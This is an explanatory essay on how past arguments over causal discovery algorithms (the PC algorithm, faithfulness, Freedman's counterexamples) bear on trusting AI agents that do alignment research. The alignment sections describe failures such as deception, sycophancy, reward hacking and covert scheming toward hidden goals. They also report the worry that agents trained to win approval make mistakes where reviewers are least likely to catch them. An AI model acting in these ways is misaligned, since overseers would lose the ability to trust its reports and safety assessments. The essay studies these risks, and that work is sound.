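# Lessons for trusting automated alignment research from past disputes over automated scientific inference

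## What causal discovery algorithms do and what automated alignment research is

A causal discovery algorithm takes data on several variables and returns the causal structures compatible with that data. Researchers have built these algorithms since the late 1980s. The best-known early ones came from Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines of the philosophy department at Carnegie Mellon University. The three, known in the literature as SGS, described their methods in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993). Statisticians and philosophers have disagreed ever since about whether to believe the output.

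Automated alignment research, which is much younger, uses AI agents to do much or all of the research on making AI systems safe and faithful to human intentions. These agents are AI systems that can write and run programs, look things up and carry out a long task without a person directing each step. A leading proposal for aligning AI systems far more capable than today's would rely heavily on the agents' conclusions, so the field has to decide when to believe them.

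### Selecting and intervening

A causal claim is a claim about what would happen if somebody changed something. Most data record only which things occurred together. The statistician David Freedman, of the University of California, Berkeley, centred his criticism on this gap. *From Association to Causation via Regression* (Freedman, 1997) describes two procedures. In one, an investigator selects the subjects for whom a variable X already has the value x and averages their values of another variable, Y. In the other, the investigator sets X to x for some subjects and then averages their Y. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced notation that distinguishes the resulting quantities as P(Y | X = x) for selection and P(Y | do(X = x)) for intervention.

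Freedman's illustration uses made-up but realistic rates of cervical cancer. Per 100,000 women, there are 200 cases among those exposed to both herpes and chlamydia, 116 among those exposed to herpes alone, 180 among those exposed to chlamydia alone and 80 among those exposed to neither. The rate for all women is 100. If the two infections cause the cancer, eliminating both should lower the overall rate to 80. But the figure of 80 comes from women who happen to have neither infection, and epidemiologists at the time favoured the view that certain strains of human papilloma virus (HPV) cause the cancer and that herpes and chlamydia are only markers of exposure to HPV. On that view, eliminating the two infections would leave the rate near 100. The table of rates is the same in either case, so no analysis of it can show which view is correct.

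On the HPV account, sexual contact with infected partners exposes women to both herpes and HPV, the virus that does the damage. This makes sexual contact a confounder, a common cause of two variables, often unmeasured, that makes them move together without either causing the other. An experimenter who assigns X at random avoids this problem, because a coin toss doesn't depend on anyone's past. Often nobody can run the experiment, because it would cost too much, take too long or harm people.

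Social scientists in that position have relied for more than a century on regression, which fits an equation expressing one variable as a weighted sum of others. Freedman's earliest example is George Udny Yule's 1899 study of poverty in England, where parishes could support poor people inside or outside the poorhouse. Yule found that in metropolitan districts between 1871 and 1881, each extra percentage point of growth in the ratio of outside to inside support went with about 0.75 percentage points more growth in the number of paupers, after allowing for changes in population and age. Outside support may have created paupers, but it may also be that districts with many paupers could not build poorhouses fast enough, or that generous districts drew poor people from elsewhere. Yule withdrew the causal claim in a footnote: "Strictly, for 'due to' read 'associated with.'"

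### Causal graphs and conditional independence

SGS wanted a method that would get further than regression with the same kind of data. Their basic object is the causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly causes the second. In the simplest setting, following the arrows from a variable never leads back to it, so no variable causes itself, even indirectly. A graph of the HPV account would have arrows from sexual contact to herpes, chlamydia and HPV, and the only arrow into cancer would come from HPV.

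Missing arrows leave traces in data. If that graph is right, herpes and cancer go together in the population at large, but among women with the same HPV status a herpes infection carries no further information about cancer. Herpes and cancer are then conditionally independent given HPV. In general, X and Z are conditionally independent given Y when P(X, Z | Y) = P(X | Y) × P(Z | Y), so that anyone who knows Y learns nothing about Z by finding out X. For variables with a joint normal distribution there is a simple test. Write r(XZ) for the correlation of X and Z. Their correlation given Y, known as the partial correlation, is

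[r(XZ) − r(XY) × r(YZ)] ÷ √[(1 − r(XY)²)(1 − r(YZ)²)],

and X and Z are conditionally independent given Y exactly when it equals zero.

Conditioning can also make independent variables dependent. If you roll a red die and a blue die, the red result gives no information about the blue one. But once you know that the total is seven, you can work out the blue result from the red one. The total is an effect of both dice, and two independent causes become informative about each other once their common effect is known. Causal discovery gets most of its arrowheads from this asymmetry between common causes and common effects.

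### The PC algorithm, step by step

The standard early causal discovery algorithm is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. *Automated Search for Causal Relations*, by Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues, describes its two phases. The first determines which variables to connect, and the second determines the direction of as many of those connections as possible.

1. Connect every pair of variables with a line that has no arrowhead.
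2. Test each connected pair for independence, first without conditioning on anything, then given one other variable, then given two, and so on. Take the conditioning variables only from the current neighbours of one member of the pair. When a test finds independence, delete the line and record the set of variables that separated the pair. Stop when no variable has enough neighbours left to supply a larger set.
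3. Find every triple in which lines connect X to Y and Y to Z but no line connects X to Z. If Y does not belong to the set that separated X from Z, draw X → Y ← Z. A variable in Y's position, with two arrowheads meeting at it, is a collider.
4. Draw the further arrows that these force. Suppose A → B, a line without an arrowhead connects B to C, and no line connects A to C. Then draw B → C, because the opposite direction would make B a collider that step 3 should have found. If A → B → C and a line connects A to C, draw A → C, because the opposite direction would close a loop. Repeat until nothing changes.

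Step 4 has one more rule, for a rarer arrangement of four variables. If A → B ← C with no line between A and C, and D has plain lines to all three, the algorithm draws D → B. An arrow from B to D would force arrows from A and C into D, making D another collider, which step 3 would already have found.

Step 2 made the algorithm practical by reducing the number of tests. The algorithm's predecessors, one by SGS and one by Thomas Verma and Pearl, conditioned on every possible subset of the remaining variables. With 20 variables, there are 262,144 subsets for each pair, so those programs could handle only a few variables. The PC algorithm first deletes the edges it can using small sets, and each deletion leaves fewer neighbours to condition on in later tests.

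An example with three variables shows how the algorithm works. Let X and Z be independent standard normal variables, and let Y = X + Z + U, where U is independent noise with variance 1. (Freedman uses the same construction.) X and Z have correlation zero, and each has correlation 1/√3, about 0.58, with Y. Given Y, the formula above puts the correlation between X and Z at −1/2, because when the total is fixed, a larger X tends to mean a smaller Z. The algorithm starts with lines connecting all three variables. In the first round of tests it finds that X and Z are independent, deletes the line between them and records the empty set, since it didn't condition on anything. The other two lines remain, because X and Y are still correlated given Z (about 0.71), as are Z and Y given X. Y is not in the empty set, so step 3 gives X → Y ← Z. The algorithm never tests whether X and Z become dependent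 given Y. It needs only the result that they are independent without conditioning on Y, because any other orientation of the two lines would make them dependent, barring a coincidence.

Now suppose that X affects Y and Y affects Z. Let the correlation of X with Y be a, and that of Y with Z be b. The correlation of X with Z is then a × b. All three pairs are correlated, so the first round deletes nothing. In the second round, the top of the formula is ab − ab, which is zero, so the algorithm deletes the line between X and Z and records Y as the separator. Because Y is in the separating set this time, step 3 draws no arrowheads. Step 4 then has nothing to extend, and the output is X — Y — Z, with no directions.

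These data cannot support a stronger conclusion, because the three correlations would still be a, b and ab if the chain were reversed or if Y were a common cause of X and Z (a fork). The graphs differ only in what they imply about interventions.

| Graph | X and Z | X and Z given Y | Setting X changes | Setting Y changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, X → Y → Z | dependent | independent | Y and Z | Z |
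| Reversed chain, X ← Y ← Z | dependent | independent | nothing else | X |
| Fork, X ← Y → Z | dependent | independent | nothing else | X and Z |
| Collider, X → Y ← Z | independent | dependent | Y | nothing else |

The first three rows form an equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply the same independences. Two graphs belong to the same class when they connect the same pairs and have the same colliders between unconnected pairs. The PC algorithm therefore returns a picture of a class, which SGS call a pattern. It has an arrow where the direction is the same in every graph in the class and a plain line where the direction varies. Christopher Meek proved in 1995 that the rules in step 4 find every arrow shared by the whole class. How informative the pattern is depends on how many lines the tests delete. If every pair among three variables stays dependent whatever one conditions on, the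 tests delete no lines, and all six causal orderings remain possible. Freedman uses examples with three and four variables to make the same point, that the SGS methods work best when few pairs are connected.

In a good case, the method can predict the effect of an intervention that nobody has carried out. Suppose the collider example also includes a variable W that depends on Y and on no other variable in the set. In the tests, W is independent of X and of Z given Y, which leaves a plain line from Y to W. Step 3 orients X → Y ← Z as before. Step 4 then gives Y → W, since the opposite arrow would create a new collider at Y. The program has therefore inferred from observations alone that changing Y would change W.

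With real samples, the program has to infer independences from statistical tests, and the user chooses how strict those tests are. Spirtes and colleagues acknowledge that this setting, the significance level, does not measure how far to trust the finished graph, because the algorithm runs many tests in sequence without correcting for their number. They treat it as a search parameter and usually run the program at several settings to see which features of the graph persist.

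Inferring arrows from independences relies on three assumptions. The causal Markov assumption is that a variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. Faithfulness means that every independence in the data comes from missing arrows, not from effects that cancel exactly. The third assumption is that there are no unmeasured confounders, so the data include every common cause of the variables under study. Given all three, a graph without loops and unlimited data, the PC algorithm returns the correct pattern. A related algorithm, FCI, allows for unmeasured confounders, but its conclusions are usually weaker. Faithfulness concerns quantities that nobody observes, and Freedman's chief complaint about it is that no finite body of data can test it directly.

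The two camps disagreed about how much such a result is worth. SGS put their methods into a program called TETRAD and applied it to data from sociology, biology and psychology. Spirtes and colleagues think that causal discovery without automation looks hopeless in fields such as brain imaging and genetics, where a study may have tens of thousands of variables and little background knowledge to narrow the possibilities. Freedman and the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys wrote together against the programme. Freedman held that the algorithms produce causal conclusions only because their designers assumed causation at the start, and that SGS had no real success to show for them.

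### Automated alignment research

An AI system is aligned if it does what people intend. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes alignment in a job advertisement, *Researcher, Alignment Science*, as training models to understand what users are asking for, act on it faithfully within safety constraints, verify what they did and report their limitations honestly. Known failures include deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the measure of success instead of doing the task).

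Some kinds of research on such failures are easier to automate than others. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical research, which designs and runs experiments, conceptual research, which works out what to aim for and how to measure it, and the direct work of making a particular system more aligned. Empirical research requires much the same skills as ordinary AI development, so Cotton-Barratt expects agents to take it over first. Conceptual research is harder to hand over because it has no verifiable signal of progress. Cotton-Barratt classes the design of benchmarks, the standard tests used to score AI models, as conceptual, although in practice the same people often do both empirical and conceptual research.

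The case for automating alignment research is largely about speed. The philosopher Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that once AI labour speeds up the development of more capable AI, safety work that still depends on slow and scarce human researchers will fall behind. Carlsmith takes an intermediate goal from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, because anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the MVP. This does not show that people can build either, and Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that they cannot.

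As of late 2026, AI agents do a large share of the daily work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The company also announced that it had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These figures cover all kinds of AI research, and hours of use are a poor guide to progress. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, describes a similar division of labour. Anthropic's model, Claude, matches or beats skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but does much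 worse at choosing goals.

In two Anthropic projects, agents did alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents work on how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than they are. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, received scores, and shared findings and code on a forum. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned teams of five agents to each of ten known failures. Each agent surveyed the literature, wrote up a training method before seeing any result, trained a small model with it, and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours. In both projects, people chose the problems and the measures of success, and the agents outscored the human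 baselines.

How much people still contribute seems to depend on the part of the research. Chen and colleagues found that giving the agents a human researcher's idea to start from did not improve their results. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), by contrast, reports that humans still play a pivotal role, above all in coming up with ideas. The different settings probably explain the disagreement. Chen and colleagues gave their agents finished benchmarks to improve on, whereas the agents in *Aligning Autoresearch* had to create benchmarks, the part of the work that Cotton-Barratt expects to be hard to automate.

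### Each generation helping to assess the next

The larger plan is for agents to help establish that their own successors are safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who work at the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and doubt that the plan is safe as it stands, describe its steps in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. Developers first satisfy themselves that Agent 0 is not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Many copies of Agent 0 then work alongside human researchers to align Agent 1 and gather evidence about it. They combine this evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is safe, or more exactly P(Agent 1 is not scheming | evidence). If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy Agent 1, and it joins the workforce that assesses Agent 2. The hope is that each increase in capability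 stays small enough for Agent N to do whatever extra research Agent N+1 requires.

Humans do less of the work as the sequence goes on. Early on, they set the research directions, judge how far experimental results carry over to other settings and put together the assessment, while agents write code, build test environments and monitor other models. Later, agents propose new lines of research and new measures, and increasingly write the assessments too, in terms that may become unfamiliar to human readers. Bowkis and colleagues compare the remaining human role to that of a funding body reviewing the results of a grant. Carlsmith's alignment MVP would not require humans to step back that far, since the quality of its work could still depend in part on human supervision.

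Errors in such a sequence accumulate. If each assessment had a 95 per cent chance of being right, given that all the earlier ones were, ten in a row would be right only about 60 per cent of the time. So, as Bowkis and colleagues explain, anyone assessing an agent that will do alignment research must also estimate whether people will be able to judge that agent's research well enough to assess the next generation of agents.

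### Conclusions that users cannot easily check

Causal discovery and automated alignment research have little in common technically, but in both, a machine produces conclusions that its users cannot easily check. The direct test of a causal graph is to intervene and see what happens, but investigators use causal discovery algorithms mostly where they cannot intervene. The direct test of an AI system's alignment would be to place it where it could do serious harm and watch, which nobody can do safely. Researchers instead use alignment proxies, which are measurable stand-ins, such as an honesty benchmark, for a property they cannot measure directly. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), a summary of the work by Chen and colleagues, concedes that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging" even though benchmarks for particular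 failures exist. A good score shows how a model behaved in the situations tested. Predicting what it would do elsewhere, with more at stake, requires a further inference, just as predicting the effect of eliminating herpes required an inference beyond the table of cancer rates.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the fuller write-up of the same project, describes an early experiment that shows how large that step can be. One Claude model, Sonnet 5, acted as the researcher and trained an early version of another, Opus 4.8. The resulting model came close to the released version's alignment scores, but those scores covered only the ten failures under study, and the paper warns against reading them as a finding about alignment overall.

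The comparison is imperfect, and the differences mostly make the newer problem look harder. The PC algorithm is a short, fixed procedure. Anyone can rerun it on the same data with the same settings, mathematicians can prove theorems about it, and it leaves a line without an arrowhead where the data cannot settle the direction. An agent's research report reflects many decisions about what to test, how to read the results and what to include, and no theorem gives conditions under which its conclusions are correct. Some of the work consists of hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training an agent to win human approval on these tasks concentrates its mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. SGS and Freedman could argue over a list of stated assumptions, but someone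 has to draw up that list before critics can debate a safety assessment written by agents.

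## Proofs of correctness and the assumptions behind them

SGS's assumptions came with a theorem that the PC algorithm returns the correct pattern from an unlimited sample if the causal Markov and faithfulness assumptions hold and there are no loops or unmeasured common causes. The dispute has mostly been about how useful this theorem is for real data, where the sample is finite and the assumptions may be false.

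### How the proof works

The causal Markov assumption guarantees that a missing arrow produces an independence. If no arrow connects X and Z, at least one of them, say X, does not affect the other, so X is independent of Z given the direct causes of X. Faithfulness guarantees the converse, that two variables are independent only if no arrow connects them. Under faithfulness, PC therefore never deletes a line that belongs in the graph, and the direct causes of X always remain among X's neighbours. If no arrow connects X and Z, the algorithm eventually conditions on exactly those causes, finds that X and Z are independent, and deletes the line between them.

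The arrowheads follow by similar reasoning, applied to triples in which lines connect X to Y and Y to Z but not X to Z. If Y is a common effect of X and Z (a collider), conditioning on it makes them dependent, so no set that separates X from Z can contain Y. Otherwise, Y passes dependence between them, so every separating set must contain it. One recorded separating set is therefore enough to tell whether Y is a collider.

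All this concerns the whole population. A method is Fisher consistent if it would give the right answer when applied to that population. *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) describes what happens with samples. The tests of independence become reliable as data accumulate, so for any one faithful distribution the probability that the algorithm errs shrinks towards zero, a property called pointwise consistency. In 1997 Freedman had granted SGS something like Fisher consistency but doubted that they could claim anything stronger for linear models, since several graphs can fit the same data. SGS were right on this narrow point, because the algorithm is meant to identify the equivalence class of graphs, which the data do determine under the assumptions.

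### What FCI and LiNGAM assume instead

The FCI algorithm drops the assumption that there are no unmeasured common causes, so its conclusions are weaker. It still assumes faithfulness, now for a larger graph that includes the unmeasured variables. The simplest case in Robins and colleagues has two variables, with X earlier than Y. If X and Y are independent, then by the SGS reasoning X does not cause Y, because an effect could stay hidden only if a confounder cancelled it exactly. If they are dependent, no conclusion follows, because a hidden common cause would explain the dependence as well as an effect of X on Y would.

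To infer that one variable does affect another, the method needs at least a third variable. Suppose X comes before Y and Y before Z, and the only independence among them is that X and Z are independent given Y. Then Y must cause Z. A hidden common cause of Y and Z would make Y a collider, so conditioning on Y would make X and Z dependent, which contradicts the independence we supposed.

Shimizu and colleagues introduced LiNGAM (short for "linear non-Gaussian acyclic model") in 2006. It keeps the assumption of no unmeasured common causes but drops faithfulness. Instead, it assumes that every effect is linear and that the noise in each variable is independent of the rest and does not follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Under these assumptions, it can direct every arrow in the graph, even when there are only two variables and PC cannot direct the arrow between them.

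For example, suppose two fair coin tosses are each scored +1 or −1. Let X be the first toss and Y the sum of both. When Y is predicted from X, the error is the second toss, which is independent of X. When X is predicted from Y, the best linear prediction is Y/2, and its error is 0 when Y is 2 or −2 but 1 or −1 when Y is 0. This error is uncorrelated with Y but depends on it, so Y is not the cause. If X and the second toss were replaced by independent normal variables, the error would be independent of the predictor in both directions and the asymmetry would vanish.

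Non-normal noise also makes some cancellations detectable. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) gives an example with three independent noises N1, N2 and N3, each with variance 1, where X1 = N1, X2 = X1 + N2 and X3 = 2·X1 − X2 + N3. X2 directly lowers X3, while X1 raises both. In terms of the noises, X2 is N1 + N2 and X3 is N1 − N2 + N3, so their covariance is 1 − 1 = 0. A program that works from correlations would wrongly delete the line between X2 and X3 from the graph. But when the noises are not normal, X2 and X3 remain dependent, and a test for dependence beyond correlation can detect this.

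| | PC | FCI | LiNGAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Markov assumption | needed | needed | needed |
| Faithfulness | needed | needed | not needed |
| No unmeasured common causes | needed | not needed | needed |
| Linear effects and non-normal noise | not needed | not needed | needed |
| Output with unlimited data | a class of graphs | a wider class, allowing hidden causes | a single graph |

### Causation by assumption

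Freedman objected that none of this mathematics turns association into causation. The theorem is true whether the arrows of the underlying graph represent causes or mere associations, and the arrows that the algorithm finds represent whatever the underlying ones do. Freedman borrowed a slogan from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, "No causes in, no causes out." The objection is logically correct, and SGS had themselves listed the links between causation and probability among their axioms. It leaves open whether those axioms are modest or strong assumptions.

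Freedman's best-known counterexample bears on the price. It consists of two theories about the same three measured variables, X, Y and Z.

Theory 1 is the collider from the last section's run of the PC algorithm. In this theory, X and Z cause Y, and Y = X + Z + U, where X, Z and the error term U are independent standard normal variables.

In theory 2, Y comes first. It is normal with mean 0 and variance 3. Later, nature generates three further errors V1, V2 and V3, independent of Y and of one another, each normal with variance 1/3, and then

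X = Y/3 + V1 − V2,
Z = Y/3 + V2 − V3,
U = Y/3 + V3 − V1.

Now Y causes X and Z. The three equations add up to X + Z + U = Y, as before. The variance of Y/3 is 3/9, or 1/3, so X has variance 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1, and so does Z. The covariance of X with Y is 3/3 = 1, as in theory 1. X and Z both contain Y/3, which contributes +1/3 to their covariance, and V2 with opposite signs, which contributes −1/3, so their covariance is 0.

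For normal variables, the means, variances and covariances fix the whole distribution, so the theories make the same predictions about anything observed without intervening. But raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit in theory 1 and has no effect on Y in theory 2. PC returns X → Y ← Z for either data set.

The example does not contradict the theorem, because theory 2 breaks its conditions. V2 is an unmeasured common cause of X and Z, which PC does not allow for. FCI does, but Freedman points out that a user who warns the program about omitted variables still gets the answer that Y cannot cause X or Z. Once unmeasured common causes are allowed, only faithfulness excludes theory 2, since X and Z are independent there because of an exact cancellation rather than missing arrows. The example also depends on normality. If Y and the V's had some other distribution, X and Z would be uncorrelated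 but dependent, as in the example from Kugler and colleagues, and the data could be used to distinguish the two theories.

The difficulty can arise even without hidden variables. In another of Freedman's examples, X causes Y and Z, which both cause W, and the only unmeasured variables are independent errors. He picked three of the four coefficients more or less at random (0.1925, 0.2873 and 0.1245) and solved for the fourth, 0.2063, so that Y and Z would be independent given W as well as given X. The resulting correlations fit the original graph and the reversed graph, in which W causes Y and Z and they cause X, exactly equally well. PC would delete the line between Y and Z after whichever of the two independence tests it ran first, and the order of the tests would decide the direction of the arrows.

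### Why near-independence is not enough

Even if we grant faithfulness, it justifies deleting arrows from a causal graph only when an independence is exact. Freedman develops this objection from work by James Robins, an epidemiologist at Harvard. Suppose a hidden variable U may affect three measured variables, X, Y and Z, and X may also affect Z directly. We want to know whether Y affects Z. If X and Z are exactly independent given Y, faithfulness requires us to delete the arrows from X to Z and from U to Z. This removes the confounding, so the whole association between Y and Z is causal. But if the conditional covariance of X and Z is 0.00001, we can't delete either arrow, and U may account for all of the association.

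Suppose X and Y have correlation 0.5, and Y and Z have correlation 0.4. If X and Z have correlation 0.2, they are independent given Y and the inference holds. If their correlation is 0.20001, a hidden cause U can reproduce all three correlations without any effect of Y on Z, but U must have a correlation of 0.99998 with Y. Hidden causes that nearly duplicate Y do exist. For example, if Y is a barometer reading and Z is the weather, U could be air pressure, which affects the weather and is almost perfectly correlated with the reading. Changing the reading by moving the needle would not affect the weather.

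With samples of ordinary size, the hidden cause can be much less closely correlated with Y. Suppose the correlation of X and Z is 0.25. A hidden cause with correlations of 0.89 with Y, 0.56 with X and 0.45 with Z would account for all the correlations among X, Y and Z. A study of 400 people would usually fail to detect that X and Z are still dependent given Y, so the investigator would report that they are independent given Y and draw the arrow from Y to Z. The logical point holds even for the figure of 0.00001, but the practical problem is that a real study would also miss dependences several thousand times larger.

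### Foreign investment and dictatorship

SGS and Freedman disagreed about this point in a real example. In 1984 the sociologists Timberlake and Williams published a study of 72 countries that regressed political exclusion, the degree to which a regime shuts citizens out of politics, on foreign investment, energy development and the lack of civil liberties. The coefficient for foreign investment was positive (0.23 in standardised units, with a standard error of 0.059), and they concluded that foreign investment promotes dictatorship. But foreign investment by itself had a slightly negative correlation with political exclusion (−0.175).

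On Freedman's reading, SGS argued that a correlation of −0.175 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If it is zero, the positive effect in the regression must exactly cancel the effects along the other paths in the model. The faithfulness assumption rules out such exact cancellation, so SGS concluded that the model is wrong.

Freedman replied that with 72 countries the standard error of a correlation is about 1/√72, or 0.12, so the observed value is about 1.5 standard errors from zero. The data are compatible with a true correlation of zero, −0.175 or 0.00001, and only zero conflicts with faithfulness. He also set the correlation to zero and refitted the regression. The coefficient on foreign investment rose to 0.44, its standard error fell to 0.036, and the share of variance explained rose from 81 to 93 per cent. Assuming zero correlation, the one hypothesis that would have helped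 SGS, therefore made their opponents' regression look better. He added that even calculating the standard error requires assuming that the 72 countries are a random sample from some much larger set.

The published correlations support SGS a little more than this exchange suggests. The partial correlation between foreign investment and political exclusion, given energy development, is only −0.02. If Timberlake and Williams were right, this value would also have to come from effects that nearly cancel. But a 95 per cent interval around it runs from about −0.26 to 0.22, so it falls far short of demonstrating exact independence.

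The SGS group later returned to the example and drew a weaker conclusion from it. Spirtes and colleagues still call the regression inference unwarranted. They ran PC at a significance level of 0.12 and found that in every linear model compatible with the output, any influence of foreign investment on political exclusion is negative. If one of those models is correct, the regression included an effect of dictatorship (presumably the lack of civil liberties) among its supposed causes. Because the sample is small and the distributional assumptions are doubtful, they don't claim that their own models are particularly well supported, only that they are "at least as well supported as the regression model" and so cast doubt on conclusions drawn from it. This weaker claim survives Freedman's objection, because casting doubt on a causal model requires a rival that fits the data about equally well,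 and a rival can do that even if the correlation isn't exactly zero.

### The replies to Freedman

Defenders of the SGS programme can point out that it stated its causal assumptions openly. The 1993 book by Spirtes and colleagues has a section for each of its three axioms (the Markov condition, a minimality condition and faithfulness), a longer discussion of whether to accept them, and a separate chapter of proofs. Freedman could build theory 2 because the book had stated the condition that theory 2 violates.

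A related reply is that the alternatives assume just as much. Robins and colleagues observe that investigators commonly drop a variable from a causal study when its regression coefficient is small. Anyone who does this infers the absence of an effect from a conditional independence, and so assumes faithfulness. This counts against social scientists who reject causal discovery but keep using stepwise regression, though less against Freedman, who thought nobody had shown that either method could find causes.

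The most technical reply is that an exact cancellation has probability zero under any smooth prior distribution, one that spreads its probability without concentrating it on particular values. Cancellation requires the coefficients to satisfy an equation, such as b = −ac, whose solutions form a surface with no volume in the space of all possible coefficients. SGS proved the probability-zero result for linear models in 1993, and Meek extended it to discrete variables in 1995.

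One of Freedman's answers was that SGS worked in the frequentist tradition and could not invoke a prior only when it suited them. A stronger one was that the SGS models themselves have probability zero within larger classes of models. Figures from Robins and colleagues support this. Four variables can satisfy 18,300 distinct sets of conditional independences, and causal graphs on four variables can faithfully represent fewer than 1,000 of them. An argument from probability zero therefore depends on which class of models one chooses to sample from.

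*Causal Inference* (2025) makes the same point with three variables, A, B and D. A distribution drawn at random from those that fit the graph A → D ← B is faithful to that graph with probability one. But if it is drawn from the distributions in which A is independent of B and also of D, then with probability one no causal graph represents it faithfully. A simple example is a lamp with two switches that is on exactly when the switches agree. If each switch is as likely to be up as down, the state of the lamp is independent of either switch alone, although both control it, so PC would delete both arrows in its first round of tests.

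Judea Pearl offered a different defence in a comment printed with Freedman's article. An accidental cancellation depends on particular coefficients, so it should disappear when conditions change slightly, whereas an independence that comes from a missing arrow should persist. Pearl therefore suggested longitudinal studies under slightly varying conditions. He added that a model whose coefficients are tied together by a hidden equation is useless even if it is true, because it cannot predict the effect of changing one of them. His reply is the most constructive because it describes data that would help to tell the two kinds of independence apart. The test he suggests works less well when something maintains the cancellation. For example, a thermostat keeps indoor temperature nearly independent of the weather by adjusting the heating, and it continues to do so as the weather changes.

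### No sample size is large enough for every case

If exact cancellations never happen, near-cancellations become the main worry, and mathematical work turned to them after 1997. In *The Impossibility of Inferring Causation from Association without Background Knowledge* (1999), Robins and Wasserman examined the SGS guarantee's assumptions about hidden causes. They proved that the guarantee holds only if the prior probability of "no unmeasured common causes" is not small relative to the sample size. Where it is small, the data alone cannot identify causal relationships, even if every distribution is faithful.

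With n observations, a correlation smaller than about 1/√n is hard to tell from zero. If an effect and a confounder are both present, a smooth prior gives a probability of roughly 1/√n that they nearly cancel, which is about one in a hundred for 10,000 observations. Suppose the data show no correlation. An investigator who initially gave even odds to there being neither a confounder nor an effect should conclude that there is no effect. An investigator who initially gave that possibility a probability of one in ten thousand should find near-cancellation more likely. Robins and Wasserman argue that the second investigator is typical of epidemiology, econometrics and social science, where there are so many potential common causes that it would be surprising if none mattered.

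Robins and colleagues then restated the problem without priors by distinguishing two senses in which a method can be right in the long run. A method is pointwise consistent if, for each possible state of the world, there is some sample size beyond which it rarely errs. It is uniformly consistent if a single sample size works for every state. If a method is only pointwise consistent, a large enough sample exists, but investigators can't tell how large it is because that depends on the actual state of the world, which they don't know.

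In their example, X is the number of cigarettes someone smokes in a year, Y is a later measure of disease, and Z is everything that affects both. With all three standardised, X = aZ + noise and Y = bX + cZ + noise, so the covariance of X and Y is b + ac. If b = 0.72, a = 0.9 and c = −0.8, smoking does great harm, yet the covariance is 0.72 − 0.72 = 0. The theorem excludes this case because it is unfaithful. If c is −0.79 instead, the case is faithful and the covariance is 0.009, but it takes about 50,000 observations to put such a correlation two standard errors from zero. With c = −0.799 it takes about five million. For any sample size, there is a value of c that keeps the case faithful but for which an investigator using the method will probably conclude that smoking is harmless.

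The general theorem is that when there may be unmeasured common causes, no uniformly consistent test of a causal effect exists, even under the Markov and faithfulness assumptions and even if the test may answer "no conclusion". Measuring more variables does not help. Uniform consistency also fails without any hidden causes if the investigator doesn't know the time order of the variables. Stepwise regression and other methods that choose a model by searching through the data fail in the same way. Randomised experiments avoid the problem because assigning X at random removes the arrow from Z to X. The effect then equals an association, and uniformly consistent tests for associations exist.

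### How common near-violations are

Worst cases may be rare, so the theorem leaves room for optimism. In *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, Zhang and Spirtes (2003) showed that uniform consistency returns if we assume strong faithfulness. This assumption requires every partial correlation that the graph does not force to be zero to exceed some fixed positive threshold in absolute value, however low. But we can no longer defend the assumption by arguing that violations have probability zero, because it excludes a layer of coefficients with positive volume around each surface where such a correlation vanishes.

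Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) tried to measure that volume in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*. With three variables and an arrow between each pair, six partial correlations could be zero, and each corresponds to a surface inside a cube of possible coefficients. The surfaces curve, and every further variable or arrow adds more. The researchers simulated 10,000 random graphs for each setting, drew the coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1, and counted how often at least one partial correlation fell below the threshold without being zero. The table gives their results for sparse graphs with ten variables, each connected to two others on average. The middle column is a simple calculation of the sample size needed to put a correlation at the threshold two standard errors from zero.

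| Threshold | Observations needed | Share of graphs with a near-violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 400 | nearly all |
| 0.01 | about 40,000 | about 90% |
| 0.001 | about 4 million | about 70% |

So about nine out of ten of these small, sparse systems had at least one real dependence that could easily go undetected in 40,000 observations. The share rises with the number of variables and the density of the graph. Uhler and colleagues conclude that PC has fundamental limitations. For one family of graphs with many overlapping paths, strong faithfulness can hold in large samples only if the number of variables grows more slowly than the logarithm of the sample size.

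These figures depend on how the coefficients are drawn, and nobody knows which distribution describes economies or cells. An even spread between −1 and 1 includes many very weak arrows, which one might not mind an algorithm missing. When Uhler and colleagues required every coefficient to be at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in size, near-violations became less common in sparse graphs. The restriction made hardly any difference in dense graphs, because strong effects can cancel along many different paths.

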